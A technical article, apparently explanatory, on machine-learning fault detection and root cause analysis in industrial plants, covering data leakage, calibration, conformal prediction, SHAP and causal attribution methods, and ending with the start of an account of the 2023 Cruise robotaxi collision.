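A pump with half as much wear has a pump-curve residual of about −31 kPa and a normal heat balance, so the tree labels it "clogged filter". A different tree, which first checks whether the hydraulic balance is below 25 kPa, fits the training examples equally well and labels this pump correctly. An engineer who knows that a worn pump doesn't disturb the hydraulic balance might choose the second tree, or the program might find it if someone added examples of mild wear.

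An engineer can at least read the tree and notice the problem. A deep network can have the same defect, but nobody can find it by reading the network's parameters. The network that Vieira and colleagues used for bearings has about 172,000 parameters.

More complex models often identify faults more accurately. Basora and colleagues gave several classifiers the same residuals and limited each tree to four levels of questions. A single decision tree identified the right fault in 66% of cases. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, did so in 70%, and boosted trees, where each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, did so in 88%.

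*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared tree-based models with a deep network at telling apart 20 faults in 400 simulated days of the Tennessee Eastman process. A random forest reached 91%, boosted trees 93% and a bidirectional LSTM 99%. A bidirectional LSTM is a neural network that processes each sequence of readings forwards and backwards. This suits faults that unfold over time, but in a running plant the network has to wait for the later readings.

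### Recordings of the same bearing

High scores can also come from a flaw in the test. Data leakage occurs when the data contain a link between readings and labels that won't exist in real use. With bearings, this usually happens because recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training set and the test set. Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a model can learn to recognize bearing 12 and label it "damaged outer ring" without learning how a damaged outer ring affects vibration. What it learned about bearing 12 won't help it diagnose a replacement bearing.

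In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers removed leakage. But keeping whole bearings out of training also leaves fewer bearings to train on, which could have caused part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues therefore varied only the test set and kept each trained network the same. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a recording with a given fault scores higher than one without it, and averaged it over the fault types. Random guessing gives 50%. These are the results for networks that used the raw vibration signal.

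| Dataset | Bearings absent from training | Same bearings, different load, speed or severity | Later part of the same recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Case Western | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On the Paderborn data, a network that seemed almost perfect performed close to chance on bearings absent from its training data. Features designed for bearing faults reduced the problem but did not remove it, with an AUROC of 77% on these bearings. The middle column matters most for reading the literature, because a test under a different load looks like a fair test of generalisation. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, nine split their data by operating condition, eight split it at random, and one did not explain its split. All but one of the 18 reported scores above 97%.

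A few studies reported strong results even when no bearing appeared in both the training and test sets. The original Paderborn paper, for example, reported 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these studies' results.

Leakage also distorts the choice between simple and complex models, because a model with more capacity can memorise more bearings. Vieira and colleagues compared their deep network with a random forest that used hand-made features, testing both on bearings that neither had trained on. The fourth dataset comes from Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

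| Dataset | Random forest (AUROC) | Deep network (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 85.6% | 93.1% |
| Paderborn | 69.8% | 79.6% |
| Case Western | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| Hanoi | 80.5% | 76.9% |

Neither is better in every case, and results varied a lot depending on which bearings were tested. On the Paderborn data, the standard deviation was around 13 to 16 points. Training on more bearings helped, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. To improve a classifier, plant operators should collect data from more machines before collecting more hours of data from the same ones.

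A detector's AUROC may not show how it would behave in use. When Vieira and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the network raised a false alarm on 7.6% of the other Ottawa recordings. On the Paderborn data, the false-alarm rate was 60%.

Bearings are only the best-documented case. The same risk exists in simulated data if windows from one run end up in both sets.

### What the probability refers to

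Even with a fair test, a classifier's probability depends on how common each fault was in the training data. Suppose fault A is 100 times as common as fault B, and the classifier catches 95% of B faults and mislabels 1% of A faults as B. Given 10,000 A faults and 100 B faults, it correctly labels 95 of the B faults but also labels 100 A faults as B. A "B" label is therefore right in 95 of 195 cases, or about 49%.

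If the training set held equal numbers of A and B, the same verdict would be right 99% of the time there, and the classifier's probabilities would reflect that. Engineers can correct for a different mix by adjusting the odds of B against A:

odds in the plant = odds in training × (B/A in the plant) / (B/A in training)

Here the odds in training are 95 to 1. Multiplying them by 1/100 gives 0.95 to 1, which is 49% again. The correction works only if each fault produces the same kind of readings in the plant as in training. It also requires knowing how common each fault is, which is a guess for a fault that occurs once in ten years.

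In the launcher study, the share of fault alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common faults are. Basora and colleagues report that on the final test, 6% of healthy cases triggered a false alarm, 34% of faults went undetected, and 91% of fault alarms were correct. These figures are consistent if healthy and faulty cases are equally common, but the final test set was 85% healthy. At that mix, the same error rates would make only about 66% of alarms correct. If one case in a thousand were faulty, about 1% of alarms would be correct.

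Rare faults also make training harder. If A is 100 times as common as B, a classifier that always predicts "A" is 99% accurate. Olivain, Tiefenbacher and Kohl write in *Bayesian Structural Learning for an Improved Diagnosis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) that supervised learning tends to treat the few faulty units as noise or outliers. They propose learning a Bayesian network instead, scored by how much information it gives about the fault. They tested this method partly on data from a car component, and report that it performed as well as leading classifiers and was easier to interpret.

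Engineers often compensate for a rare class by repeating or synthesising its examples, or by discarding examples of the common class. This interferes with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated classifier gives windows an 80% probability of a fault, about 80% of them are faulty. To measure the mismatch, engineers group predictions by probability, compare each group's average with the observed frequency, and average the gaps. Basora and colleagues found a mismatch of about 4 percentage points for their fault detector, which rose to about 14 when they resampled or reweighted the data. Moving the decision threshold instead gave similar classification results without changing the probabilities.

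A classifier can be well calibrated without being very accurate. The single decision tree in the same study was right only 66% of the time, but its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average. An operator could still find such a tree useful, because its probabilities usually show when it is likely to be wrong. But calibration applies to the mix of faults in the data used to check it, so a plant with a different mix also needs the odds correction.

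### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of possible faults instead of one label. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies it to fault detection. Each label's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives it, so an unlikely label has a high score. The set is meant to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the engineers accept.

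Suppose the engineers accept an error rate of 10% and have 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. They compute the score of the true label in each case and take the 90th lowest score as the limit. If that score is 0.75, every label with a probability of at least 25% goes into the set. For the earlier case, with 70.5% for the pump, 26% for the filter and 3.5% for the meter, the set is {worn pump, clogged filter}. This is similar to the result from a signature matrix when two faults share a row, and the technician checks both.

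The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces large sets. The guarantee requires the new case and the labelled cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. A new operating mode or a different mix of faults breaks this assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that coverage can be unacceptably poor for individual predictions. For example, if the set always contains fault A and never fault B, it includes the true fault in 10,000 of 10,100 cases. This 99% coverage satisfies a 95% guarantee, even though the set misses every case of B.

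An engineer would usually want conditional coverage, where the guarantee also holds for particular groups or readings. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that even checking for this is difficult. For a short list of faults, engineers can compute a separate limit for each one, but a 95% guarantee for fault B then requires at least 19 independent recordings of B, and many plants have none.

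### New operating modes and real plants

When a plant changes its product or production rate, its normal readings change too. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) includes a test on the Tennessee Eastman process with 28 faults, a healthy state and six operating modes. A classifier with no adaptation to the mode under test averaged 79.2% accuracy, with 88.5% in the best mode and 67.0% in the worst. One method of adapting the training data raised the average to 84.5% but lowered accuracy in the best mode to 85.0%. An engineer who uses such a method therefore has to check every mode, which again requires labelled data.

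The step from simulator to plant is larger and has much less evidence behind it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues want to use their methods on pilot plants, where staff change conditions deliberately and often. The system would have to distinguish those changes from faults, and such plants typically have no fault labels. Basora and colleagues plan to test next on a bench with real motors and valves. In their 2021 survey, Löwenmark and colleagues found many attempts to transfer models between laboratory datasets, often with good results, but none that applied transfer directly to process plant data.

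### Two faults at once

An ordinary classifier assumes that exactly one label is correct. If the pump is worn and the filter is clogged, it can report only one of the two faults. Adding a label for every combination of faults quickly becomes impractical. The nine properties in the launcher simulation have 512 combinations of normal and abnormal, and the researchers simulated only 11 of them.

Vieira and colleagues recommend a separate yes-or-no detector for each fault, so that several can respond at once. Engineers can then set lower thresholds for the more dangerous faults. If no detector responds, the machine may still have a fault that nobody trained a detector for. The approach is also hard to test on real combinations of faults. Only three of the Paderborn bearings have natural damage to both rings, so Vieira and colleagues left them out of their Paderborn tests.

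### Faults that were never in the training data

A supervisor needs a way to recognize when a fault matches none of the causes it was trained on. The simplest is to reject a case when even the highest probability is low, but softmax can assign a high probability to an unfamiliar fault. Li and colleagues tested this method and five others on the Tennessee Eastman process. They trained on healthy operation and 12 faults, then added one unseen fault for testing. On average, the six methods wrongly rejected 1% to 2% of the known conditions, but each mistook more than half of the unknown faults for known ones.

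The same fault produces different readings in different operating modes, so a boundary wide enough to cover them all can also include unknown faults. Li and colleagues therefore divide the training examples of each fault into clusters, which roughly correspond to modes. They measure how far a new case lies from the nearest cluster of its predicted fault and reject the case if that distance would be unusually large for a genuine example of that fault. Their method accepted 1.3% of unknown faults and rejected 1.1% of known conditions.

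They also tried it on a laboratory rig that resembles the cooling loop, with a heat source, a condenser, and a possible blockage in a pump and another in a pipe. They trained the classifier on healthy operation and one blockage, and used the other blockage as the unknown fault. Their method was right in 99.7% of cases and one of the older methods in 99.5%, while the other five ranged from 23% to 48%. The result is encouraging, but the test used the same operating modes as the training. In a new mode, healthy operation might also lie far from every cluster, so the operator would see "unknown fault" when the plant had only changed its settings.

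Every such detector depends on a threshold that has to be justified. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) combines two thresholds for bearings. The first rejects a case that lies more than three standard deviations from its class, a limit that is only as reliable as its assumption of a normal distribution. The second applies to a comparison of two distances and was chosen by trying different values, which doesn't guarantee that it will suit the next unknown fault.

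Basora and colleagues use a conformal threshold for their out-of-distribution detector, which looks for data unlike the training data. The detector flags a window if the autoencoder rebuilds it unusually badly, and they set the threshold so that no more than 1% of familiar windows should exceed it. As they acknowledge, this guarantee assumes independent samples, but windows from the same run depend on each other. When one flagged window was enough to flag a whole run, the detector flagged 9 of 60 runs with a fault it had been calibrated on.

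The detector identified all the artificial unfamiliar runs. But the researchers made these by shifting or inverting existing signals, which put them far from the training data, and a real unknown fault could be much closer. The 1% limit covers only false alarms on familiar data, so it can't be used to estimate how many unknown faults the detector would miss.

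## Why can a correct fault label still miss the root cause?

A classifier can identify a real fault and still miss the root cause. Suppose a bearing in the cooling loop's pump starts to break up, and the water carries metal fragments into the filter and clogs it. The pump still delivers its normal pressure, so the residuals exactly match those of a clogged filter, and the classifier outputs "clogged filter". That label is correct, but the root cause is the failing pump, because it comes earlier in the causal chain and is on the list of candidates. If a technician only cleans the filter, fragments from the pump will soon clog it again.

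In a case like this, the classifier selects the label that best fits the readings. A feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input variables, shows which readings moved the classifier towards that label, here mainly the hydraulic balance. The technician needs to know which fault produced the event, and that is a question about the plant rather than the classifier.

Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, use an overheating machine tool to illustrate the gap between identifying a fault and finding its root cause. An explanation of the alarm points to the temperature reading because that reading triggered it. The cause might be the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle, and finding it takes further work.

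A model can be highly accurate without identifying the root cause. *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) describes two models that predict the same fault. One relies on how the fault physically spreads, while the other relies on a shortcut, such as a quirk of one operating mode. A test that only counts correct labels gives both models the same score.

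### A shock that travels down a chain

Three readings are enough to show the problem in numbers. Each is a deviation from its normal value, and they obey these equations:

X1 = N1

X2 = 2·X1 + N2

X3 = 3·X2 + N3

The noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations form a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its causes and its own noise.

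Now N1 jumps to 5 while N2 and N3 stay at 0. The readings X1, X2 and X3 become 5, 10 and 30. Their variances in normal operation are 1, 5 and 46, so the squared deviations, each divided by its variance, are 25, 20 and 19.6. An anomaly score that adds these up is 64.6, with X1 contributing 39%, X2 31% and X3 30%. An operator who saw those shares would think three things had gone wrong at once.

The equations, however, show that the whole anomaly entered through N1. Resetting N1 to 0 brings all three readings back to 0, while resetting N2 or N3 changes nothing because they were already at 0.

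X1 has the highest score in this example, but that depends on the value of N2. If N2 is 2 at the same moment, X2 becomes 12 and its score rises to 28.8, above X1's 25. Any value of N2 above 1.18 is enough, which occurs about 12% of the time. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case with two variables, in which a strong disturbance and ordinary noise make the effect look more extreme than its cause. The paper's remedy is to score each variable given the values of its direct causes. In the example chain, X2 = 10 is exactly what X1 = 5 should produce, so X2 is not surprising.

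### What SHAP and LIME explain

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output. If F is the set of all n inputs, the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their observed values and the others vary as they do in a set of background data. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. The shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output.

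The chain's anomaly score is a sum of three separate terms, each of which averages 1 in normal operation, so the SHAP values are 24, 19 and 18.6. These values explain the score faithfully, but they also reproduce its mistake, because the score doesn't account for X1 driving X2 and X2 driving X3.

A more accurate model can make the attribution worse. Suppose engineers train a model to predict X3 from X1 and X2. The best possible prediction is 3·X2, since X1 affects X3 only through X2. If the background data vary the two inputs independently, SHAP attributes the full 30 to X2 and nothing to X1, even though the shock entered at X1. If the background data keep the normal correlation between the inputs, SHAP attributes 15 to each for the same model.

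LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near a single case with a simpler one. Maged and colleagues describe a linear version, in which the program creates many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It gives a copy at distance d from the original the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results and reports the coefficients.

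When the readings are near 5, 10 and 30, the coefficients for the chain's anomaly score are 10, 4 and 1.3. Each coefficient measures how much the score changes when a reading rises by one unit, so switching from kilopascals to bars would change the coefficients. Per standard deviation, they are 10, 8.9 and 8.8, the same nearly even split as before.

The methods can also disagree with each other. On simulated fault data with ten features, Maged and colleagues found that LIME's feature ranking for one case differed notably from a random forest's ranking for the whole dataset. Both rankings can be correct, because a feature may matter in one case but rarely in others.

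Attributions are useful for checking a classifier. If SHAP shows that a bearing classifier relies on a frequency unrelated to the damage, engineers have probably found a leak in their training data. But the top-ranked input does not necessarily identify the broken part.

### How contribution plots smear a fault

Process engineers had this problem well before SHAP existed. Many plants monitor their readings with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which healthy readings move together. The monitor treats the part of each new sample that lies outside those directions as error, and raises an alarm if the sum of the squared errors exceeds a limit. A contribution plot then shows each reading's squared error as a bar, and the operator looks for the tallest.

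Suppose two pressure gauges normally move together, by 4 kPa on the first for every 3 kPa on the second. The direction of this normal movement, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). The first gauge then develops a fault that makes it read 10 kPa too high, while the second still reads correctly, so the deviation is (10, 0). Its part along the normal direction is (6.4, 4.8), which leaves an error of (3.6, −4.8). The squared errors are about 13 and 23, so ranking the gauges by squared error would wrongly identify the healthy gauge as the source of the fault, with 64% of the total.

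The monitor treats part of the faulty reading as a real rise in pressure. Such a rise would have raised the second gauge's reading by 4.8 kPa, so that gauge appears to read 4.8 kPa too low. Engineers call this smearing. They usually rescale readings to equal variance first, but with only two gauges, the monitor then attributes the fault equally to both instead of to the wrong one.

More sensors reduce the problem. If three gauges normally move by equal amounts and the first reads 6 kPa too high, the errors are 4, −2 and −2, and the squared errors are 16, 4 and 4. The faulty gauge now has the largest squared error, but the two healthy gauges together still account for a third of the total.

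Engineers can also calculate how much of the total squared error would disappear if they adjusted only one reading. With three gauges, adjusting the faulty one removes the entire error of 24, while adjusting either healthy one removes 6. With two gauges, adjusting either one removes all the error, because a single relation between two gauges can show that one of them is wrong but not which. A conflict set with two members has the same limitation.

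So far the only fault has been in a sensor. When a pump wears or a pipe leaks, the readings from healthy sensors really do change. Correcting for smearing would therefore still leave the operator with several tall bars and no indication of which came first in the causal chain.

### Attributing an outlier to its causes

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, use the Shapley formula to divide the abnormality of one chosen reading among the noise terms of all the variables that influence it, rather than to divide a model's output among its inputs. Their method requires a causal graph without loops, an equation for each variable, and the ability to work backwards from the readings to the noise values.

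The chosen reading gets an outlier score S = −log P, where P is the probability of a value at least that extreme in normal operation. (The logarithm is the natural one.) The method then replaces some of the noise terms with random draws from their normal distributions, lets the equations carry the effects downstream, and checks how likely the outlier still is. If I is the set of terms already replaced, the contribution of term j is

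C(j | I) = log [ P(outlier, with I replaced) / P(outlier, with I and j replaced) ]

The result depends on which terms went first, so the method averages over all orders with the Shapley weights.

For the chain, X3 = 30 has an outlier score of about 11.5. The last column of the table divides it up.

| Variable | Squared standardised deviation | X3 after resetting the variable's own noise to 0 | Contribution to the outlier score of X3 |
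|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| X2 | 20.0 | 30 | −1.0 |
| X3 | 19.6 | 30 | 0.1 |

X1's share is slightly more than the whole score. The small negative value for X2 means that, on average, ordinary noise at X2 would have made such an extreme X3 more likely than the observed N2 = 0 did.

The "noise" the method infers can come from a changed connection between variables as well as from random fluctuation. If the coefficient between X1 and X2 changed from 2 to 4, a reading of X1 = 5 would produce X2 = 20, and the method would infer N2 = 10. It would correctly locate the trouble at X2 but would not show that the coefficient had changed. Many plant faults change a connection in this way. The clogged filter, for example, alters the relation between pressure and flow. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) therefore extends the method to treat changed connections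 as separate possible causes.

The training data determine what counts as normal, and therefore how blame is divided among causes. Suppose the loop loses its flow because the running pump trips, which happens on one day in ten, and the standby pump doesn't start, which happens once in a thousand attempts. When an outcome requires several independent events, each gets blame in proportion to −log of its probability. The trip gets 2.3 and the failed start gets 6.9, or three quarters of the total. Many engineers would agree with that split, but a manager might reasonably worry more about a pump that trips every ten days. And if a pump was already worn throughout the training period, its wear counts as normal and gets no blame.

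Budhathoki and colleagues tested the causal method on 1,000 random linear systems, where they disturbed between one and five noise terms and knew the correct ranking of causes. The method did better than a simple ranking by standardised deviation. When they removed 10%, 20% and 40% of the links from the graph, its rankings got worse as more links disappeared, but never worse than the simple ranking. Missing links are a fairly mild error, however, and the researchers warn that there is no reason to expect sensible results if the equations are badly wrong.

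The method was also applied to a gauging station in England just below where three rivers meet. It attributed four extreme flows in March 2019 mostly to peaks upstream. That is plausible, but nobody had an independent record of the actual causes, and a method that always attributed extreme flows to upstream peaks might have done as well.

### Working with less causal knowledge

Few plants have a reliable equation for every variable. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) do without these equations by assuming one dominant root cause. One version of their method also does without the causal graph.

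The Smooth Traversal method uses a graph but no equations. It picks the variable whose outlier score rises most above that of its most abnormal direct cause. In the harder version of the chain, where N1 = 5 and N2 = 2, the outlier scores are 14.4 for X1, 16.3 for X2 and 16.0 for X3. The rise is 14.4 at X1, which has no causes in the graph, 2.0 at X2 and zero at X3, so the method correctly picks X1. The Score Ordering method, which doesn't use a graph, picks the variable with the highest score and therefore wrongly picks X2.

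Score Ordering has a mathematical basis. A disturbance rarely causes a much stronger one, and the probability that an effect's outlier score exceeds its cause's by Δ is at most about e^(−Δ). The method is therefore a good guide when the scores are far apart, but a poor one here, where they differ by only 2.

Both methods also need many healthy records to measure extreme scores. An outlier score estimated by counting records can't exceed the natural logarithm of their number, so the maximum with 1,000 healthy records is 6.9. Measuring a score of 14.4 directly takes about 1.7 million. With only 1,000, all three readings in the chain would reach the maximum, and Score Ordering would have a three-way tie. Smooth Traversal is less affected, because X1 still shows a rise and the others don't.

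Okati and colleagues compared these methods on random systems with 50 variables. They disturbed one noise term by two to three standard deviations and checked whether each method ranked the right variable first. The best three were Smooth Traversal, the full causal method of 2022, and an older method that traces abnormal readings back through the graph. Score Ordering did less well, though it improved as the disturbance grew. A method that assumes linear relations did considerably worse, probably because many of the test systems weren't linear. On this evidence, having a correct graph matters more than having exact equations when there is only one fault.

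*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a known causal graph and allows feedback loops. It assumes linear relations and a strong disturbance. The method calculates the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, from healthy data and multiplies it by the abnormal readings. In theory, only the root cause and its direct causes then stand out in the result.

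For the original shock at N1, the result is (5, 0, 0), which singles out X1. For a shock of 5 at N2 instead, the readings are 0, 5 and 15, and the result is (−10, 5, 0), so the healthy X1 stands out more than X2. A second step corrects this by discarding any variable whose own reading is normal, which leaves only X2. The disturbance still needs to be strong, however. In the N1 case, the 5 is only 2.2 times the normal spread of that entry, so a monitor could easily miss it.

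If the root cause lies on a feedback loop, its direct causes on the loop may also be abnormal, so the method returns a shortlist of candidates. A controller that works well causes a bigger problem. The theory assumes that disturbances never cancel exactly, because that would be a rare coincidence, but a controller that holds a reading on target produces cancellation by design. If the flow meter in the cooling loop reads low, the controller opens the valve until the meter shows 10 litres per second again. The step that discards normal readings would then discard the meter, which is the root cause.

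Timing also complicates diagnosis, because a cause may act at once, after a delay, or through something the plant has stored. In *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies*, Schwarz, Oberpriller and Klaassen (2026) extend the 2022 method by treating each variable at each recent time step as a separate candidate cause. They tested it on a simulated factory in which a battery limits how much power the site draws from the grid. The outliers were peaks above 1,500 kW, and the seven injected causes included a blocked temperature sensor, a failed battery and a sudden rush of work.

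To establish the true cause of a peak, the study ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the injected fault and once without. A peak counted only if it was absent or smaller without the fault. The study reports that the method can find both the variable and the time of the cause if it looks far enough back.

The time window for diagnosis has to be longer when disturbances affect the plant for longer. In one scenario, the battery suddenly loses charge and its controller starts to recharge it. This disturbs the charging cycle for a long time, and some peaks come so much later that a short window would leave out the original loss. A long window takes much more computation because it includes more candidates, and the number of orders to average over grows with the factorial of the number of candidates.

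Schwarz and colleagues also point out that outliers in a controlled system seldom have a single cause. For example, a surge in demand becomes a peak only if the battery fails to absorb it. This weakens the assumption of one dominant cause in the plants where a diagnostic supervisor would be most useful.

### Learning the causal graph from plant data

When no graph exists, engineers may use causal discovery algorithms to infer from data which variables influence which. A common approach is to look for correlations that vanish when other variables are held fixed. In the chain, X1 and X3 are correlated, but not among samples with the same X2. The algorithm therefore leaves out a direct link between X1 and X3 and draws X1 – X2 – X3.

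It can't yet add the arrows, because if the noise is Gaussian, a chain that runs backwards, from X3 to X2 to X1, can fit the healthy data equally well. But the diagnosis depends entirely on the arrows' direction. The table shows how much of each reading, in standard deviations, its direct cause leaves unexplained after the shock at N1.

| Reading | Unexplained under X1 → X2 → X3 | Unexplained under X3 → X2 → X1 |
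|---|---|---|
| X1 = 5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| X2 = 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| X3 = 30 | 0 | 4.4 |

The first graph blames X1 and the second mainly X3, and no amount of healthy data would show which is right.

Extra assumptions can determine which way the causal arrows point. Some algorithms use timing, since causes come before effects. LiNGAM uses the shape of the noise when it isn't Gaussian, but Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues note in *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) that it requires linear relations without loops. Deliberate experiments are more reliable. An engineer who moves the valve and sees the flow change knows that the valve caused the change, though operators may not allow many such tests on a running reactor.

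Causal discovery is particularly difficult in industrial plants. Feedback control is probably the worst obstacle, because it removes the correlations that the algorithms rely on. In the cooling loop, the controlled flow reading hardly varies and shows almost no correlation with the valve position. An algorithm could easily omit the link between them, even though the valve strongly affects the flow.

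Hidden common causes create correlations between variables that don't influence each other. If a production line warms two separate cooling loops, their valves will open together. In the river study by Budhathoki and colleagues, rain and temperature affected all the rivers at once, so estimating the relations by regression would have given biased results. They instead used the physical fact that most of the water passing one station also reaches the next.

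Slow sampling hides the order of events. A change in pressure crosses a small loop in well under a second, so a logger that stores one value a minute will show the pump, the valve and the meter changing together. Averaging over longer periods doesn't help if some effects are immediate and others are delayed. In the simulated factory, the battery changes the power draw almost at once, while a machine may take several minutes to affect it after starting work.

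Finally, engineers have few faults to learn from. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* notes that they often have only one abnormal sample or a handful. They have far more healthy data, but a plant that runs steadily provides little variation. A graph learned from such data may also become wrong when a fault occurs, for example if a leak lets water bypass the exchanger.

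### What a link in a graph means

Because of these difficulties, engineers often draw the graph themselves or learn a looser kind of graph. Graph neural networks can run on any of these graphs. Li and Groth argue that the choice of graph is a safety-relevant assumption because each kind supports different conclusions.

| Graph | What a link records | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
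| Similarity | Two readings are statistically related | Recognising patterns that occur together | The relation may be spurious |
| Topology | Two parts are physically connected | Describing how the plant is built | A connection doesn't guarantee causal influence |
| Propagation path | Engineers expect a fault to spread this way | Reasoning about how a known fault spreads | It may not cover unseen faults |
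| Temporal causal | One variable affects another, at once or later | Locating a root cause | It depends on its assumptions and on data quality |

The cooling loop shows why a piping diagram is not a causal graph. The pump is upstream of the meter, but a meter that reads low lowers the pump's pressure through the controller. Someone who looked for the cause of that low pressure only upstream of the pump would rule out the meter.

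In software, the arrows in a dependency graph may even need reversing to show how a fault spreads. Budhathoki and colleagues describe a shopping website whose web service calls a database. The dependency graph has an arrow from the web service to the database, but a delay travels from the database to the web service.

Li and Groth also discuss functional models, which record what each part of a plant is for and how it serves a higher goal. For the loop, such a model might record that the pump provides pressure so that water can remove heat. The model helps an operator see which function is at risk, but building it takes expert work. Li and Groth report that other researchers have used these models to filter a classifier's explanations, so that operators see only causes that fit the physical process.

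Wrong links waste computing time, and because a graph network passes information along them, they can also amplify a misleading pattern and produce an explanation that looks physically sensible. Li and Groth did not test their argument experimentally, and the research they review only partly supports it. One team built known propagation paths into a neural network but tested it only on selected faults from the Tennessee Eastman process. Another combined expert knowledge with data for nuclear plants and reported strong results in simulation, but listed locating root causes as a limitation.

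### A near-perfect score on a water-treatment plant

In July 2026, Evangelatos and colleagues reported results that seem much better. They used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with six stages of pumps, valves and sensors, where researchers have staged cyberattacks. When the analysis included enough variables, the top-ranked variable was always a correct one, while a competing method scored close to zero.

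The method assigns an "energy" to every combination of readings, low for normal combinations and high for unusual ones. It then ranks each variable mainly by how steeply the energy changes when only that variable's reading changes. The ranking also accounts for how the variables interact and how each one behaves across many plant states. The links between variables come from the plant's layout and control logic and have no direction.

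Evangelatos and colleagues compared their method only with GNNExplainer, which finds the smallest part of a graph that preserves a neural network's prediction. As they acknowledge, this identifies which inputs influenced the model. GNNExplainer's low score confirms that explaining a model is different from finding a cause, but it is little evidence of how the new method compares with other ways of finding causes. The study includes no causal attribution method, no contribution plot, and not even a ranking by largest deviation, which might do well when an attacker forces a sensor to an absurd value.

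The ground truth is also imprecise because it comes from annotations that list the sensors and actuators "affected" during each attack. If a list includes parts that only reacted to the attack, a method can be marked correct for naming a symptom. The study also doesn't report how many attacks it scored, so "always correct" could mean dozens of cases or very few.

The method's top choice was usually wrong with few variables and always right with many, although a longer list of candidates should make the task harder. Over the full ranking, both methods did get worse as variables were added. The researchers credit the better top choices to the richer information in the larger models. Another possible reason, which they don't test, is that the smaller selections left out the attacked sensor, in which case no method could have named it.

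In the chain, a diagnosis based on a graph without directions can be wrong. For Gaussian readings, the natural energy function is quadratic, and its slope is the precision matrix times the readings, which Schkoda and Janzing also calculate. After a shock of 5 at N2, the slopes for X1, X2 and X3 are 10, 5 and 0 in size, so the healthy X1 ranks first. If the readings are standardised beforehand, the slopes are 10, 11.2 and 0, and X2 narrowly ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of units, and there is no second step to remove a variable whose reading is normal.

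Evangelatos and colleagues acknowledge that their graph doesn't establish causal direction. In their main example, an attacker holds a tank's level reading at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the tank overflows. The method's ranking agrees with this account, but the researchers rely on the control logic and the timing to establish that the false reading affected the pump and not the reverse. A stricter test would give several causal methods the same layout and control logic, and count a hit only when the top-ranked variable is the one the attacker manipulated.

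## Does safe action require a correct diagnosis?

An operator who sees the cooling loop's valve creeping open can protect the equipment without knowing why it is opening. Turning the equipment down reduces the heat the water has to carry away. This helps if the pump is worn or the filter is clogged, and it does no harm if the meter reads low. The technician will need to know the cause to repair the loop.

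Other responses suit one cause and make another worse. A driverless car selected one of these in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

### A frontal collision classified as a side impact

At about 9:30 that evening, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

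Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to work out why the car had moved, and published a redacted version of the firm's root cause analysis (Cruise, 2024). The decision to move came from the car's collision detector, which served as a diagnostic supervisor. When its inputs crossed a threshold, the detector registered a collision, estimated the severity and selected a response, based partly on what the car had hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right. The car made an emergency stop and stayed in place after some collisions, and pulled over to the edge of the road after others. The detector classified this collision as a side impact and selected the pullover.

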